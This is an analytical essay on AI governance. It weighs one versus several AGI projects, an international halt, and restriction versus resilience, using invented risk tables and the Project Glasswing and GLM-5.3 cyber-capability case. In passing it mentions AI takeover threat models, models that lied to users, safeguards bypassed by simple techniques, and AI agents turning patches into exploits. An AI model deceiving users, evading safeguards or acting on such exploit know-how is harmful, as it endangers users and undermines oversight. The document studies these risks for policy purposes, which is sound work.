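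Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar calculation in a comment on the note. If hackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model from one central project and a 33% chance with each of three companies, they have a 70% chance of stealing at least one company's model. Scher added that some companies invest less in security and are easier to steal from. A reply in defense of the note was that security only has to be good enough, and that the government could probably provide very strong protection for two to five projects.

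Capture here means that a small group takes permanent control of all Western AGI. Suppose the chance of this is 2% a year with one project. With five, the group has to seize every one, and if each attempt independently has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance of capture is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. But a president using emergency powers might take all five at once, and so might someone who had built a secret loyalty into software the projects share. If such a common cause has a 0.5% chance a year, the risk of capture is at least 0.5% a year, however many projects there are.

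The table compares one, two and five projects. It assumes that a year with any theft means a loss of 30 of the worked comparison's 100 units, that capture means a loss of all 100, and that the two never happen in the same year, so only capture counts as ruin.

| Projects | Yearly chance of theft | Yearly chance of ruin | Expected harm | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2% | 2.6 | 211 |
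| Two | 4% | 0.54% | 1.7 | 87 |
| Five | 9.6% | 0.50% | 3.4 | 125 |

A single project has lower expected harm than five, but higher variance and a higher probability of ruin. Two projects have the lowest expected harm and variance, and a probability of ruin almost as low as that of five. The second project provides nearly all the available protection against capture, and further projects mostly add targets for thieves.

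Whether one project or five ranks better depends on how much harm a theft does. If it does less than about 20 units, five projects have the lower expected harm. If it does more than about 47, one project has the lower variance as well. If thieves can cause ruin themselves, for example by using a stolen model to design a weapon, one project also has the lower probability of ruin when more than about one theft in five leads to ruin.

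Two other estimates could change the result. If a common cause had a 2% chance a year, five projects would give no protection against capture. They would be worse than one project on expected harm and variance, and equal on ruin. But if merging provoked attacks that raised the single project's chance of theft from 2% to more than 4.6%, five projects would have the lower expected harm.

### When the AI takes over

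The most important objection in the comments on Forethought's note was that its conclusion depends on a low probability of AI takeover. The number of people who control an AGI matters only if people still control it. The reader who raised this didn't want a defense department or a private company to decide humanity's future forever, but would prefer almost any human group to an AI that nobody could stop.

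The invented numbers support this objection. Over ten years, the chance of avoiding capture is 82% with one project and 95% with five. If we ignore theft and count takeover and capture as equally bad, a merger would have to raise the chance of avoiding takeover by about 16% in relative terms to make up for the difference. One's view of tyranny could change that equal weighting.

If takeover has a 10% chance with five projects, the chance of avoiding it is already 90% and can't rise by 16%, so even a merger that eliminated the risk of takeover would be a mistake. If takeover has a 50% chance, a merger would be justified if it cut that to 42%, and if takeover has a 90% chance, cutting it to 88% would be enough. Two people who agree on the risk of a coup could therefore disagree about whether to merge because they disagree about the risk of takeover.

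A high chance of takeover strengthens the case for merging only if merging would lower that chance. The note's defenders doubted that it would, since a merger might intensify the race with China. Scher compared each project to a draw from an urn that contains safe and unsafe AIs. Scher thinks it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it, so one unsafe AI could be enough for catastrophe. If each draw has a 5% chance of being unsafe, five projects have a 23% chance of drawing at least one unsafe AI.

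The defenders answered that one good project might save the rest by finding and sharing a reliable way to make AI safe, or by showing experimentally that ordinary training produces systems that seek power. One of them imagined projects that each have a 2 in 5 chance of success. With five such projects, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and a 99% chance that at least one fails. Having more projects is therefore much safer if one success is enough to prevent disaster, but much more dangerous if one failure is enough to cause it. Both figures assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. The number of projects would matter much less if they all shared a hidden flaw.

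Scher gave a shared solution a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors. One defender thought that for the next few years a good project would help more than a bad one would harm, but that this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. Scher later pointed out that several companies had released models that lied to users, and that customers had kept using them. The defender agreed that this was some evidence against relying on competition to improve safety. Two projects still seemed probably better than either one or six, which roughly matches the table.

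### Stopping instead of merging

Scher would prefer an international halt to frontier AI development over either one American project or several. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Governments could build it before they agree on how dangerous AI is. The halt would then last until researchers know how to continue safely, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher, who both work on MIRI's technical governance team, think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, probably followed by human extinction.

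They want to avoid any strategy with a "substantial risk of catastrophic harm", and rate four strategies on four dangers. One of these dangers is lock-in, where harmful values or conditions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
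| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

This test is closer to probability of ruin than to expected harm. Barnett and Scher count slower benefits from AI as a drawback of the halt, but they reject any strategy with a substantial risk of catastrophe, whatever its benefits. Only the halt remains if a single "High" rating is enough to rule a strategy out, and no strategy remains if a "Mid" is enough. Their conclusion therefore depends on which rating they treat as disqualifying and on their own judgment in assigning the ratings.

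The ratings also don't support a merger. A national project would reduce misuse compared with lightly regulated companies, but it would increase the risks of war and lock-in, and loss of control is "High" for both. The table doesn't include the option Hadshar and Davidson prefer, which is several projects under strong regulation. One reader of their note suggested that a single project would be easier to stop than many, and a defender agreed. A merger could therefore make a later halt easier, if the people running the project were willing to stop.

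Barnett and Scher concede that someone could abuse the off switch for authoritarian ends, but hope that careful design and enforcement by many countries would reduce the danger. A group that captured the body in charge would control who may train AI, but it wouldn't immediately have a superintelligent system to rule with. However, a halt might have to last much longer than an AGI project. If a national project has a 2% yearly chance of capture and lasts five years, the total risk is 9.6%. To keep the total risk that low over a 50-year halt, its enforcers would have to hold the yearly chance to about 0.2%.

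A lower estimate of the probability of losing control of AI is the change most likely to reverse Barnett and Scher's ranking. If the probability is as low as Hadshar and Davidson think, a halt lasting decades gives up a great deal to prevent an unlikely disaster, and the halt's own risk of lock-in matters more. But if extinction is the default result, almost any halt that works is better than either one project or several.

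### Slow and brittle institutions

A halt would need an international body, and such bodies are slow to build. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons for AI from the history of treaties and international organizations. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The 125 parties to the round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

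A central body can also be brittle. The features that make it powerful and stable may keep it from adapting, and lobbyists need to influence only one institution. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. If a prominent central AI institution failed publicly, governments might also lose confidence in better proposals later. A decentralized system fails completely only if all its institutions break down at once.

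The same reasoning gave a 3 in a billion chance that all five independent projects would be captured, and a common cause weakens it in the same way. Cihon and colleagues themselves note that a powerful country or company can afford to send representatives to every forum, while smaller ones can't. Separate institutions can also work against each other. The 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged countries to replace the chemicals it restricted with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Nobody had the authority to settle the conflict, and countries took decades to amend the treaty.

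These cases concern bodies that make rules, whereas a merged AGI project would own the technology. They are good evidence that a central body takes years to set up and is hard to reform, but weaker evidence about how likely one is to fail disastrously, since trade and climate agreements rarely collapse suddenly. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation and a badly designed one worse. They recommend delaying centralization to see whether existing institutions coordinate. That is sensible if there is time, but a government that waits for clear evidence of failure could then need another decade to negotiate a replacement. Barnett and Scher's proposal to build the off switch in advance would avoid some of that delay.

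### If the first project wins

Having several projects protects against capture only while none can overpower the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the first project to build AGI quickly moves on to superintelligence. That project might be able to disarm other countries and prevent rivals from catching up, which would make it a world government in practice. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could keep the leader from getting so far ahead, for instance by requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model.

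If such measures failed, who ran the first project would matter more than how many others had existed. In that case, Forethought sees stronger reasons for a project led by a coalition of democratic governments under a temporary agreement. Countries outside the coalition might steal the weights or attack unless they received large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. The 2026 note is a proposal. Forethought holds its conclusions only weakly and doesn't claim that these features are desirable overall.

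A coalition could spread control without creating more targets for thieves. Suppose five governments run one project with equal votes, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of being captured by people who want to seize the project. If seizing it takes three votes, the chance of that happening is about 1 in 13,000 a year. But Forethought's other plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, so capturing the US government alone would be enough to control ordinary decisions. Either voting system would protect the other members only as long as they could still stop the project if it ignored their votes.

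## Restricting dangerous AI or strengthening defenses

Somebody has to decide who may use advanced AI, however many projects build it. Governments could keep the most dangerous capabilities from most people by licensing developers, controlling chip exports or banning the release of model weights. These policies are called nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The alternative is resilience, which means expecting the capabilities to spread and making society better at withstanding attacks and accidents. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience in "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and defended it against a critic in May 2026.

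### A single chokepoint

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that anyone can restrict it for long. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. In their May 2026 reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast this with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to bypass. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to use computing power as the bottleneck for AI, but falling costs would force governments to police smaller and smaller projects.

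They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint", while resilience "distributes defenses across society". If someone leaks a model's weights, or a technical breakthrough suddenly makes training cheap, they think the damage will be greater than if the restriction had never existed, because people who trusted it will have prepared less. Restriction can also leave many products running on the same few models, so that one flaw exposes all of them. This is the kind of common-cause failure that supporters of central control fear from distributed defense. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

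Resilience measures work closer to where the harm happens. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the message is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and secure browsers offer better protection than training a model to refuse. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, which helps against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that automatically tests software for flaws. Fuzzers have been far better than people at finding them for years, and anyone can download one. Defenders have gained more from fuzzers than attackers have because they have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that security was much worse on the early internet, when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

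Narayanan and Kapoor also object that restrictions burden companies that make useful tools rather than the criminals who misuse them. The US government once controlled exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those rules, and encryption now protects online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject every restriction, though. They consider export controls on chips a modest step and think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

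Resilience has a political weakness, which some of its advocates acknowledge. A president can restrict a few companies by decree, but resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals and businesses. The US government has a poor record at this. A small hospital gains little from good defenses elsewhere if nobody pays to secure its own computers.

### The case for restriction

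In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the opposing case. They want governments to treat advanced AI somewhat like the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Officials would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, and developers would guard model weights against theft and build in safeguards against misuse. Their strategy also relies on deterrence. A country that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI could sabotage the rival's project. Barnett and Scher thought this approach carried a high risk of war.

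Hendrycks and his coauthors doubt that wide access would help defenders in the worst cases, because designing a virus can be much easier than developing a cure, and operators of power grids and other infrastructure may leave known software flaws unfixed for years. If Hendrycks and his coauthors are right, the history of fuzzers is a poor guide to these cases, because defenders who use fuzzers can often fix a flaw with an update.

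The journalist Derek Thompson is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. His *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) calls their original essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI and accepts that the economic evidence so far fits it. But he asks what happens if they are wrong. An AI that can write code might build a better AI, which might then build an even better one, and the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage over all others. He writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." Narayanan and Kapoor read him as supporting rules that would stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous, and complain that he doesn't specify the rules.

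AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further than Thompson by predicting that such a cycle of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce systems that make most claims about AI's limits irrelevant. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't want policymakers to rely on probabilities of this kind.

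Buterin's defensive acceleration resembles resilience, but he takes the possibility of uncontrollable AI more seriously. As a last resort, he would consider temporarily cutting the world's computing power. Chips would need signatures to keep running, and these would apply to every chip at once, so the bodies issuing them couldn't shut down one company and spare another. He thinks people can achieve as much in a year of emergency effort as in a century of complacency, so the value of a pause depends on what defenders do during it.

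### Robustness instead of probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated from similar past events, as an insurer does for car accidents, or calculated from a precise model, as a poker player does from the deck. Estimates of this probability, including those from expert surveys, are therefore personal judgments, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to a restriction either, and a restriction might even make a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they see no clear way to quantify the harm of breaking that principle.

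For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected utility as a guide to AI policy and call for robust policies, which should "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if their key assumptions are wrong. Many forms of resilience seem to meet this standard. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a healthy free press would all be useful whatever happens with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "no regret" policies.

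They concede that other forms of resilience fail the robustness test. Releasing open models, making AI widely available for defense and having several regulators instead of one would all help if AI stays a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate the market and leave society more fragile if AI turns out to be normal. They recommend cautiously pursuing even the riskier kind of resilience for now, while preparing to change course. These are the policies on which supporters of central control and distributed defense disagree, so the robustness test can't settle their dispute unless it works here.

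### Testing robustness on a table of harms

The harm figures below are invented one-time totals, not yearly losses, and 100 again represents everything that could be lost. Restriction does some harm even if AI stays controllable, because it slows useful work and gives a few people more power.

| Policy | AI stays controllable | AI becomes uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 10 | 40 |
| Wide access | 3 | 100 |

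Restriction does 7 units more harm than wide access if AI stays controllable, and wide access does 60 units more harm than restriction if AI becomes uncontrollable. A strict test of robustness rejects both policies, because each does extra harm when its assumption about control is wrong. A looser test that allowed 7 units of extra harm but not 60 would favor restriction, which is the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

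Expected harm can rank the two policies, but it needs a probability. If u is the chance that AI becomes uncontrollable, the expected harm of restriction is 10 + 30u and that of wide access is 3 + 97u. The two are equal when 67u is 7, so restriction has the lower expected harm once u is above about 10%. More generally, let a be the extra harm that restriction does if AI stays controllable, and b the harm it prevents if AI doesn't. Then

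Chance above which restriction is better = a ÷ (a + b)

With a at 7 and b at 60, the threshold is 7 ÷ 67, or about 10%. But if restriction also fails badly against uncontrollable AI, so that the harm is 90 units instead of 40, b falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 7 ÷ 17, or about 41%. A person who put the chance of uncontrollable AI at 25% would favor restriction in the first case and wide access in the second.

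Decision theorists have proposed rules that need no probabilities. One is worst-case choice, Gardiner's maximin applied to harms, which selects the policy whose largest possible harm is smallest. Restriction can do at most 40 units of harm and wide access can do 100, so the rule selects restriction. It would still select restriction if restriction could do 99 units of harm.

A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the policy that would have been best in hindsight. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Restriction has a regret of 7 if AI stays controllable and 0 if it doesn't. Wide access has regrets of 0 and 60 in the same two cases. Restriction's largest regret is smaller, so it is the better choice under this rule too.

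| Harm from restriction if AI becomes uncontrollable | Expected harm favors restriction if the chance is above | Worst-case choice | Largest regret: restriction, wide access | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | Restriction | 7, 60 | Restriction |
| 90 | 41% | Restriction | 7, 10 | Restriction |
| 95 | 58% | Restriction | 7, 5 | Wide access |
| 110 | never | Wide access | 10, 0 | Wide access |

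The rules in the last two columns don't require a stated probability, but each leads to the same choice as minimizing expected harm at a particular probability of uncontrollable AI. When each of two policies is better in one of two possible futures, minimax regret always picks the policy that would have the lower expected harm if the futures were equally likely, so its choice changes in the table when the threshold passes 50%. Worst-case choice here picks the policy that would have the lower expected harm if uncontrollable AI were certain, because both policies do the most harm in that future. People who use either rule therefore choose as if uncontrollable AI were far more likely than Narayanan and Kapoor would accept.

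A "no regret" policy does avoid the problem, because it reduces harm in both futures, so nobody needs to know which is coming. Suppose better defenses lower every number in the table by 2 units, after subtracting their own cost. Everyone should want them, but a and b don't change, so choosing between restriction and wide access remains as hard as before. Defenses that work best where access is wide can also affect that choice. Cutting the harm from uncontrollable AI to 60 under wide access and to 30 under restriction would raise the threshold from 10% to about 19%. Such defenses weaken the case for restriction, but the choice still depends on how likely uncontrollable AI is.

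Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the figure of 40 is too low. They write that measures based on nonproliferation "increase the very risks they are intended to defend against", since they encourage developers to build more autonomous systems with more access to people's data. If restriction would do more than 100 units of harm even against uncontrollable AI, as in the last row, wide access is better in both futures, and the choice doesn't depend on how likely each one is. This argument would be much stronger than the appeal to robustness, but it doesn't fit well with their concession that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence.

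Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to invest in evidence is more convincing. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then settled the question with more measurements. In the first table, if the chance of uncontrollable AI is at the threshold of about 10%, either policy has an expected harm of about 13. Knowing in advance which future was coming would make it possible to choose the right policy each time, lowering the expected harm to about 7. This calculation uses the method Narayanan and Kapoor reject, but it supports their view that reducing uncertainty should be a major goal of policy. However, AI researchers, unlike the astronomers, may not get their answer before the danger arrives.

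### How long a restriction lasts

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on its own. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave it to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. A single company used central control to strengthen many separate defenders. The software developer Simon Willison approved at the time, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

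In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, took less time, releasing GLM-5.3 with openly available weights in August.

Anthropic's researchers then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on a test that involves attacking the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. On these results, the restriction was effective for about four months.

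Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had predicted this danger, so outside measurements are useful. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. Since GLM-5.3 was released in August, that would put it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So GLM-5.3 may have caught up on some tasks but not on others. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

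All of these figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that this kind of restriction gains months, not years. They are weaker evidence against the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because one company's decision about its own model couldn't bind a competitor in China. Tighter government control of chips might have delayed GLM-5.3, though nobody knows by how much. It would have needed either China's agreement or very effective export controls. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that nonproliferation leads to steadily more demanding controls, and this case shows how that could happen.

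The harm table's figure of 40 units under restriction assumes that the restriction lasts long enough to prevent most of the damage. If an uncontrollable AI would still reach everyone six months later, 90 is a more reasonable figure, and the threshold rises from 10% to 41%. The evidence of a short delay applies only partly here, because a model that helps criminals attack computers is much less dangerous than an AI nobody can stop. But supporters of restriction need a reason to think that restricting the more dangerous system would work for longer.

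### What defenders gained

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to such projects, and the maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

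The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. Later figures made the problem with repairs look worse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings by 2 November, but that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could confirm only 217 public fixes, or about 0.6%. Many findings were duplicates or hadn't yet reached a maintainer, but even among the roughly 5,100 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had reported, only about 4% had a public fix. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, checked 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 of them weren't security flaws.

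Garrity's count misses a lot of repair work, however. Mozilla alone made 271 fixes, more than his total, so his count can't include everything the partners fixed in their own software. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft has shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, and credits AI tools for much of the increase. Companies with their own engineers seem to have gained a lot from AI, and much more than volunteer projects have.

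Repairs can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for a fix before the finished update reaches users, and an attacker can study the code to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this on its own with $1,000 of computing. Anyone who opened a malicious web page in an affected version of Firefox could then lose their files and saved passwords. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that by November, Google had found at least one real operation in which an AI agent turned new patches into attacks without human help. A defender who is slow to repair a flaw may therefore be in more danger after the fix appears than before.

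A temporary restriction reduces later harm more when defenders fix flaws quickly. Suppose the harm that attackers can do each month is proportional to the share of important flaws that remain. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws every month, a five-month restriction lowers the monthly harm afterwards by 41%. If they fix only 1% a month, it lowers the harm by 5%, and doubling the restriction to ten months would lower it by less than 10%. Funding maintainers to fix flaws faster could therefore reduce harm more than extending the restriction by several months.

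So far, the spread of these capabilities hasn't caused a disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely holds his earlier view that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, with more attacks but no sudden jump in danger. However, a wave of serious flaws that some call "Black October" has made him nervous. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 software flaws given an official number this year, only about 200 appear on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to have used. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions about hacking. But three months without a disaster is weak evidence about rare events, and the delay itself may have prevented some harm.

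It also does not follow that restriction was unnecessary or that every defender is safe. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Repairing software that so many people depend on lowers the chance of a common-cause failure, which was the main way distributed defense could end in ruin in the worked comparison. Giving the people who maintain that software a few months' head start is therefore a sensible use of central control, provided they can make the repairs in time.

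Reaching everyone else is difficult. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, including some in power, water and healthcare, and thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. A critic of open models quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* observes that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. That is a reason to delay the release of dangerous models where possible and to use the delay to strengthen hospitals' defenses, because the gang will probably have a similar model within a year.
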